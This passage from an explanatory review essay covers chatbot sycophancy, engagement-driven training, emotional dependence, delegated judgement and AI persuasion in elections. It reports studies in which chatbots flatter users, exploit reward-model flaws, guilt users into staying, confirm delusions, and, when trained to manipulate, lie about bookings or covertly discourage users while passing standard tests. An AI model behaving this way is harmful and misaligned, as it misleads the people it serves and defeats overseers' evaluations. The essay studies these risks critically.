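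Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the model. Training on these ratings would therefore favour answers that made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. People trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. They measured people's views and intentions after a brief exchange, not what happened to their relationships.

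*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, yet people rated their answers more highly. But users do not always reward agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of agreement on trust depended on the task and on how the model expressed agreement.

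### Engagement targets and advertising

Some developers train chatbots to hold people's attention as well as earn their approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and Meta used these predictions to help select training examples.

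Meta then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

The reward model scored one version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but active users engaged 2.9% less. The new version had also started to overuse emojis. Meta has since treated a rate above 65% as a warning that a model is exploiting flaws in the reward model. This check helps catch models that score well without engaging people, but it isn't designed to catch models that engage people at their own expense.

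Higher engagement is not evidence of manipulation, since people may simply have enjoyed the characters more. Some of the gain came from letting the characters generate pictures, and they also became less preachy and refused fewer harmless requests. But Nie and colleagues do not list sycophancy among their measures for tracking replies, and a week-long test cannot show whether users later regretted the time they spent. Engagement targets could also reward a chatbot for encouraging emotional attachment.

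The case against advertising rests more on inference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn individual preferences might gradually shift those preferences in commercially valuable directions. For example, a chatbot that sells running shoes might learn to make people anxious about their fitness if its developer used sales as a reward in training or kept whichever version sold most. Showing an advertisement beside an answer does not by itself create that incentive. In the persuasion experiments, personal data made models only slightly more persuasive, although those conversations lasted only minutes.

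### Can developers train against it?

Developers can use the same training loop to reduce sycophancy if they can measure it. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad results block a launch. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) refers to a later reward signal aimed at sycophancy. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

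These large improvements are evidence against the idea that commercial pressure makes sycophancy inevitable, but OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation more directly by counting manipulative cues. However, their model always had a hidden goal of promoting one side, so the counts don't show how common these cues are in ordinary conversations.

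Standard tests can miss harmful changes in a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored about as well as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original on a common sycophancy test, while their endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. This change showed up only when the researchers separated people who deserved support from those who did not.

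Attempts to remove the behaviour during training have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues penalised unwarranted agreement, the results varied between training runs.

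Changing whose approval the model was trained on worked better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model did not become more sycophantic when none of the simulated users wanted validation. Real users will include people who want validation, but a developer can give their ratings less weight or add raters who reward a chatbot for telling them they are wrong.

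## How people become emotionally dependent on chatbots

Training for approval or engagement may also produce a chatbot that people feel they need. A person depends emotionally on a chatbot if they rely on it for comfort or company and have no workable alternative. Occasional use is much more common than dependence. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character.

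### From a late-night conversation to a habit

Suppose a recently divorced man cannot sleep. He would not call his sister at three in the morning, but a chatbot answers within seconds and never loses patience, so he tells it things he has told nobody else. Many people find it easy to confide in a chatbot. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average.

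The replies repeat his worries back to him in warm language, and he feels understood. The chatbot doesn't need to know much about him to have this effect. In the trial, even participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations rated it 13 points more personalised if the researchers had made it friendlier.

After a few weeks he opens the app whenever he feels low, without considering who else he could talk to. He calls his sister less often, and she gets used to not hearing from him. Like any other fallback, a friendship can weaken when it isn't used, and once his relationships have weakened, he depends on the chatbot.

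Many people never become that dependent, and a chatbot may help some of them stay close to other people, for instance by letting them rehearse a difficult call to a sister. The main trials last four weeks, which is long enough to observe people confiding in a chatbot and forming a habit of using it, but probably too short to see friendships lapse.

### Attachment, compulsive use and delegated judgement

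Heavy use of chatbots can involve quite different problems, though people often call all of it addiction. Someone is attached to a chatbot if they feel a bond with it and would grieve if it disappeared, even if they talk to it for only ten minutes a day. Someone uses a chatbot compulsively if they keep returning to it even though they want to stop or it interferes with their sleep or work. They may not like the chatbot much. Someone delegates personal judgement to a chatbot if they let it decide matters that depend on their own values, such as whether to leave a partner, and they may do this without feeling any affection for it.

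No diagnostic manual recognises dependence on chatbots as a disorder. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Researchers therefore use questionnaires without an agreed cut-off, so any estimate of the share of users who are addicted depends on the cut-off chosen.

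### Do chatbots make people lonely?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. The researchers assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic).

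According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever condition they were assigned.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had summarised the trial differently, reporting that people who used voice did better than people who used text when they adjusted for time spent. That adjustment can bias the comparison because participants decided how much time to spend after being assigned to a group. For example, if lonely people found the voice version more absorbing, voice and text users with equal usage would differ in how lonely they were.

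Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes, but it may not have caused them. Lonely people may use chatbots more, and a break-up during the trial could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising less. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, nobody knows whether the same changes would have happened without it.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, using software to look for emotional signs in more than 3 million conversations. They followed about 6,000 very heavy users of its voice feature. Most of the signs, such as expressing affection or seeking support, appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations for most of these users. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore hide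 the people most likely to be dependent.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) describes experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot helped about as much as talking to a person. It also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. This summary is weak support because an app company published it. The two findings are compatible, since someone who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may have less reason to go out and meet people.

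### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues partly avoided the self-selection problem by randomly assigning people to friendlier or colder chatbots. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available Meta model, by directly adjusting its internal activity. The friendliest joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

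At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. People in every group came to feel less understood.

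Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They classified 23% of participants as following that pattern. They estimate that it occurred in roughly 25% of people who talked to a friendlier version and 21% of those who talked to a colder one, or one extra case for every 23 people. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, they estimate one extra case for every 11 people.

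These figures show whether participants' ratings rose or fell over a month, not whether anyone had a clinical condition. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some sadness then is natural. The researchers also scheduled the chatbot use, so the trial provides little evidence about compulsive use. In addition to the questionnaires, participants were given the option at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did so, about twice the rate after a single conversation.

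The friendlier versions briefly improved people's mood but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up very slightly worse off (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Compared with the single-conversation group, the politics group seems to have improved while the emotional group stayed the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. For most adults, the evidence points more to little benefit than to harm.

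People became most attached to moderately friendly versions and less attached to the friendliest one. On a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), attachment peaked at about 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. A developer who trains on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people will keep enjoying a friendly chatbot, and might unintentionally make them more attached to it.

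### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people talking when they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

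In three other sets of conversations with real people, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye. If the same were true of the five apps, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would contain a reply pressuring the user to stay. The test also cannot show that the pressure was deliberate. Several of the apps host characters that users write, and a character in a romantic drama may plead because pleading fits the story.

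In an experiment with 1,161 Americans, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure to stay works. Participants chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
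| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user did not answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint made people curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. Of those who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings. Keeping people in a conversation they want to leave fits Noggle's account of manipulation, even when the chatbot pleads openly.

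An extra minute is a small harm, and the experiment does not show that such replies create dependence over months. They may even drive people away, since they increased people's stated intention to quit the app in a further experiment. But the participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in it for a year may find a plea harder to ignore.

### Handing over personal decisions

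In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for delegated judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used the term "disempowerment potential" for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Other Claude models rated each conversation so that no researcher had to read it.

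According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's claim of being stalked by intelligence agencies. Severe delegation of moral judgement appeared in 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe delegation of decisions and actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

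People mostly asked Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what to text a partner, and Claude gave a verdict or a finished message. Some sent the message and later told Claude that they regretted it and that it had not sounded like them. Asking for advice is normal, and Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as harmful in itself. But a friend might ask what the person wants before judging their partner on one side of the story.

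Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief without realizing it. This adds to the evidence that approval is a poor guide to people's interests. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, because the people who leave ratings may have changed.

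Signs of severe attachment, such as a user saying they no longer knew who they were without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Severe reliance, where the user seemed unable to get through the day without it, appeared in 1 in 2,500.

These rates are shares of conversations, so estimating the number of people affected requires assuming how often each person has such conversations. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 83,000 a day that show severe attachment. That would be about 21,000 people if each had four such conversations every day, or about 2.5 million if each had one a month. OpenAI, which measured users rather than conversations, estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment, or 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

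The rates found for Claude may also not apply to other chatbots, since about 40% of Claude's conversations involve software development. And because severe cases are so rare, small rating errors can greatly distort their estimated rates. If the rating model wrongly flagged 1 in 2,400 ordinary conversations for attachment, half of the apparent cases would be mistakes. The model did make some errors, such as flagging users for submitting to Claude as a "Master" when the users had told Claude to call them "Master".

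### Delusion and self-harm

The most alarming claims about chatbots concern people who lost touch with reality or took their own lives. The evidence comes from lawsuits, clinical case reports and estimates of how many users are in distress, and each kind supports a different conclusion.

Kirk and colleagues note that families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. In August 2025, for instance, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death. A complaint can reveal chat records, but it presents one side's account, and even complete records may not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

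In a 2025 case report, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman they had examined. She had no history of psychosis but came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Such a report makes it plausible that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but it cannot show how often this happens.

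Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude. Users shared a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the users then built on it. Some appeared to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators as a result. The researchers saw only summaries of single conversations, so they could not tell which users were ill or already held the belief.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates count users who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have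 many users in crisis. How a chatbot answers them still matters a great deal, because even a small effect on their risk could cause or prevent many deaths.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and in August it replaced the model with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Many users grieved for the old model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today," and another who had named the chatbot Rui and felt that no other model could be him. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar comments in Japanese, including one from a person who had cried all morning.

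According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), people used GPT-4o as a companion and a substitute for a therapist. After a backlash over its removal, OpenAI restored it for paying users, then withdrew it again in February 2026.

When the companion app Replika restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, after regulators raised concerns about minors, some users said that their companion was gone. Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* reports on a study of 54,861 Reddit posts made before and after major changes to Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities. Upset users are more likely to post, so these figures cannot show how many users grieved.

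Grief probably explains only part of the protests over GPT-4o, though *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests interpreting them as grief rather than as a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15% described personal experiences with the model, and a similar share discussed how OpenAI had treated its users. Other posts were about users' rights or the arrangements for the transition. Some people had lost a companion, while others had lost a tool they preferred or objected to having no say in the change.

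People who had lost a companion chatbot noticed at once and could switch to another within minutes, so by the dependence test they technically had a substitute. But they were attached to one particular model, which only OpenAI could run. A person in crisis at three in the morning may need comfort within the hour, but finding a therapist or rebuilding a friendship takes weeks or months.

OpenAI said in January 2026, near the end of GPT-4o's run, that only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, though that could mean several hundred thousand people. A company cannot reasonably keep every old model running, particularly one with known faults, and users may have loved GPT-4o partly because it agreed with them so readily. But a therapist who retires would normally warn patients and refer them to someone else, whereas in August 2025 GPT-4o disappeared from users' accounts overnight. One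 user wrote that they wished they had had a chance to say goodbye.

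## How influence on individuals becomes influence on populations

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o overnight, hundreds of millions of people began talking to a different model. Whatever that model tended to say about a subject then reached everyone who asked about it. A political campaign or a foreign government has no such audience, so even if its chatbot is very persuasive, it may have little effect on a population.

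### The arithmetic of reach

The average movement of opinion in a population is roughly

effect per conversation × share reached × share that persists − what opponents undo

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people by 5 percentage points, 10% of voters talk to it, and a third of the effect lasts until polling day. The average voter then moves by 5 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points. If the 5 points mean that five people in every hundred switch sides, one voter in 600 has switched. In a state with 3 million voters, 5,000 people would switch, changing the margin by 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

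| Change to the example | Effect (points) | Share reached | Share that persists | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | one third | 0.17 |
| Chatbot three times as persuasive | 15 | 10% | one third | 0.50 |
| Effect does not fade | 5 | 10% | all | 0.50 |
| Half of voters reached | 5 | 50% | one third | 0.83 |
| Half of voters reached, no fading | 5 | 50% | all | 2.50 |
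| Rival reaches 8% with equal success | 5 | 10% against 8% | one third | 0.03 |

Reach has the most room to grow. Effects of about 15 points are already near the top of what experiments have found, and persistence cannot exceed 100%, but one message may reach a thousand people and another may reach 50 million. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in exposure than in persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

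The formula assumes that the people a campaign reaches resemble the people in the experiments. But those who accept an invitation to chat may already agree with the campaign, leaving it few people to persuade.

### What a vote costs a campaign

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. In the second, which covered three policies, a chatbot was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second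 campaign advertisements.

The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, which costs $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, lowered it to $48. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, says the published version gives a range of $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

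The $100 figure rests on a very pessimistic view of advertising. Participants had to watch the video, whereas people at home can ignore it, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. They also used a high price of 5 cents per viewing, which gives

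$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

With the median answer, a vote would cost about $7. The researchers did not adjust the chatbot's effect downward, although they acknowledge that it may be overstated. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

Their finding that traditional methods are easier to scale has better support. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of payment on Meta, only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain about 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption and nearly 300,000 under the median one.

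Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments. But a more persuasive model does not make more people click on an invitation. Text messages may help campaigns reach more people, since people already read them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

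### Invented people and invented majorities

Covert operators can influence people who never agreed to talk to a chatbot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible swarm of AI-controlled accounts that keep separate identities and memories while working towards a shared goal. The accounts would adapt to people's responses and need little human oversight. They would also vary what they say, whereas older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time.

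Schroeder and colleagues worry most about fabricated consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think. Suppose 50 residents are discussing a proposed bypass in an online group, with 30 against it and 20 in favour. If one operator adds 25 invented residents who support it, 45 of the 75 accounts are in favour, and the real minority looks like a majority. The invented residents provide no independent information, because the same operator controls them all.

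Much of this is still a projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of such swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". Earlier operations also give reasons for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits that held back human operators. Removing those limits would not necessarily bring the content to people outside that 1%.

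Most of the AI-assisted influence operations that investigators have caught had small audiences. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations, and that its models did not seem to have meaningfully increased their reach. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that foreign operators have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns. Graphika, an analysis firm, studied three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the midterms, which drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. These cases may understate the problem, since the best-hidden operations are the least likely to be reported.

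Operators can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already use, whose answers may seem more credible than an anonymous post. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that language models would absorb them. In October 2026, a likely AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

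The error did not last. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that when its journalists tested the tools after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. The danger is therefore greatest in the first hours or days, before reliable sources have published anything for a chatbot to find.

### The same answer for everyone who asks

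People bring their questions to assistants such as ChatGPT, so an assistant can reach them without paid advertising. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots and about 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. AFP cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information.

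With an audience of that size, even a slight slant could matter. Suppose an assistant's answers move regular users by half a point, 40% of voters use it regularly, and the effect doesn't fade because they keep asking it questions. The average voter then moves by 0.2 points, more than in the campaign example, even though each conversation there was ten times as persuasive. A shared default pushes everyone the same way, whereas the effects would largely cancel if users' assistants leaned in different directions.

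Experiments have found that people adopt an AI system's slant without being the target of an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans discuss political topics and budgets with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People moved towards the slanted chatbot's side even when it conflicted with their own party's. The researchers slanted these systems deliberately, so the results show how a slanted default could influence people but not whether commercial assistants do so now.

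CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT questions from their own accounts before the 2026 midterms, then repeated the test with 167 people afterwards. Two other language models rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). When ChatGPT had access to its memory of a user, its answers leaned slightly towards that user's party, though after the election the lean was small enough to be due to chance. This kind of slant mostly reinforces what people already think and would largely cancel out across an evenly divided electorate.

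The second test also found changes that affected everyone. When users said what they cared about and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named one candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards. Most of those 34 favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but a week after the election none did. No newspaper editor could change what so many people read so quickly, though these results are preliminary and a company may have good reasons to change its sources after a vote.

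The companies that supply the models may gain more influence than the campaigns that use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for, even if all campaigns have equal access. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes groups on the left and right that study what chatbots say about candidates, including one that advises on how to change what they say.

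Assistants can also affect an election through errors, without changing anyone's mind. A voter who is told the wrong registration deadline may miss it and lose her vote. NPR reports on a study of seven chatbots in October 2026, in which 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude and Copilot made most of the clear errors across all types of question. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the test, though the researchers said they got comparable results from its ordinary web version.

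### One global source instead of many local ones

An assistant with no political slant could still make a society's beliefs less accurate if it replaced sources that each knew one subject well. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this with a model of how beliefs spread. People start with their own estimates of some fact and repeatedly average them with the estimates of people they listen to, until everyone agrees. An AI aggregator combines what people currently believe and feeds the result back to them:

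new belief = (1 − β) × average of the people one listens to + β × AI's output

Here β is how much weight a person gives to the AI.

Suppose farmers know about the soil and nurses know about the local hospital. The right answer on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start with an answer of 0. A local aggregator, such as a farming newspaper, uses only the beliefs of the group that knows its topic. A global aggregator covers both topics but gives each group the same weight on both.

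The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with twice as many farmers as nurses, in which people are three times as likely to listen to someone from their own group. The global aggregator weights the groups equally, and everyone sets β at 0.3. For the local aggregators, β is 0.4 in the group that knows the topic and 0.2 in the other. All the aggregators update at the same moderate speed.

| Source of information | Final belief about soil | Final belief about the hospital |
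|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| One global aggregator | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.88 | 0.63 |

With one global aggregator, the final belief about soil equals the farmers' share of influence, and the final belief about the hospital equals the nurses' share. The two shares add up to 1, so improving one belief worsens the other by the same amount. Local aggregators avoid this because farmers can have most of the influence on soil while nurses have most of it on the hospital. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that replacing local aggregators with a global one always worsens learning on at least one topic, and in this example it worsens both.

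A global aggregator that retrains quickly learns from beliefs it has just helped to shape. Above a certain retraining speed, no range of training weights reliably improves learning across different plausible societies.

These results are theoretical, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss would be. The theorem also depends on the global aggregator using the same weights for every topic. A real language model may learn to give more weight to farmers on soil and nurses on hospitals, especially if it can search for sources and evaluate them. The concern is more realistic where first-hand knowledge is scarce online. If a local newspaper closes because its readers ask a chatbot instead, the chatbot loses the reports it would have used to answer them.

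### The case against mass persuasion

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about generative AI in elections are overblown. Voters already see far more political material than they can take in, so producing more does not mean that anyone will read it. Misleading content mostly reaches people who were already looking for it. Voters' choices also depend on party loyalty, their friends and their own experience, which a message rarely outweighs. And if one campaign gains an advantage from AI, its rivals can adopt the same tools.

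Research on real campaigns supports them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the chatbot cost estimates, and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Experiments with chatbots find larger effects, but they pay participants to engage. Even David Rand, who helped run several of these experiments, says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a major obstacle (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

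This is a strong reason to expect little influence from AI-made advertisements or fake accounts, which compete with everything else for attention. It is a weaker reason to expect little from everyday assistants, because their users have already chosen to pay attention. People also cannot be counted on to resist an argument just because a machine made it. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Competition between campaigns does little to correct a slant in an assistant that supporters of both sides use.

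### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 gave the sceptics some support. CNA reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than 90% of this spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Democrats won a large victory, as many polls had predicted. Talarico won in Texas despite the false video and an AI-generated advertisement showing him defacing a Bible. Some strategists thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone.

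However, these advertisements did not run in randomly chosen races, so Republicans might have done even worse without them. Most of the money also went to a familiar method that AI had made cheaper, so these races provide little evidence about the effect of conversations with chatbots.

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but their efforts appeared minimal, and the expected surge around election day did not come. The agencies may have missed some activity. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, states and companies had weakened before the vote.

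Election results would reveal AI's influence on voters only if it were very large. Polls are often wrong by two or three points, so when a result is close to the polls, AI could still have moved one voter in 600, or even one in 50. To detect a smaller effect, researchers would need to randomly vary what an assistant tells different users and follow those users for months.

A covert operation can do serious damage even if it persuades very few people. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, who had little support in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The constitutional court annulled the result after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. The documents pointed to coordinated accounts and paid influencers more than to AI. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed, but Romanians had to vote again in May 2025.

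## How dependence and manipulation reinforce each other

Romania could repeat its election because it still had judges, polling stations and people able to count votes. A society would find it harder to correct a mistake about AI systems if its members needed those systems every day and also relied on them for information.

People who cannot manage without an AI system use it more and may come to trust it. As their skills fade and their other sources of information disappear, they become less likely to notice when it is wrong or manipulating them. Its influence may then discourage them from giving it up or supporting limits on it, which makes them more dependent.

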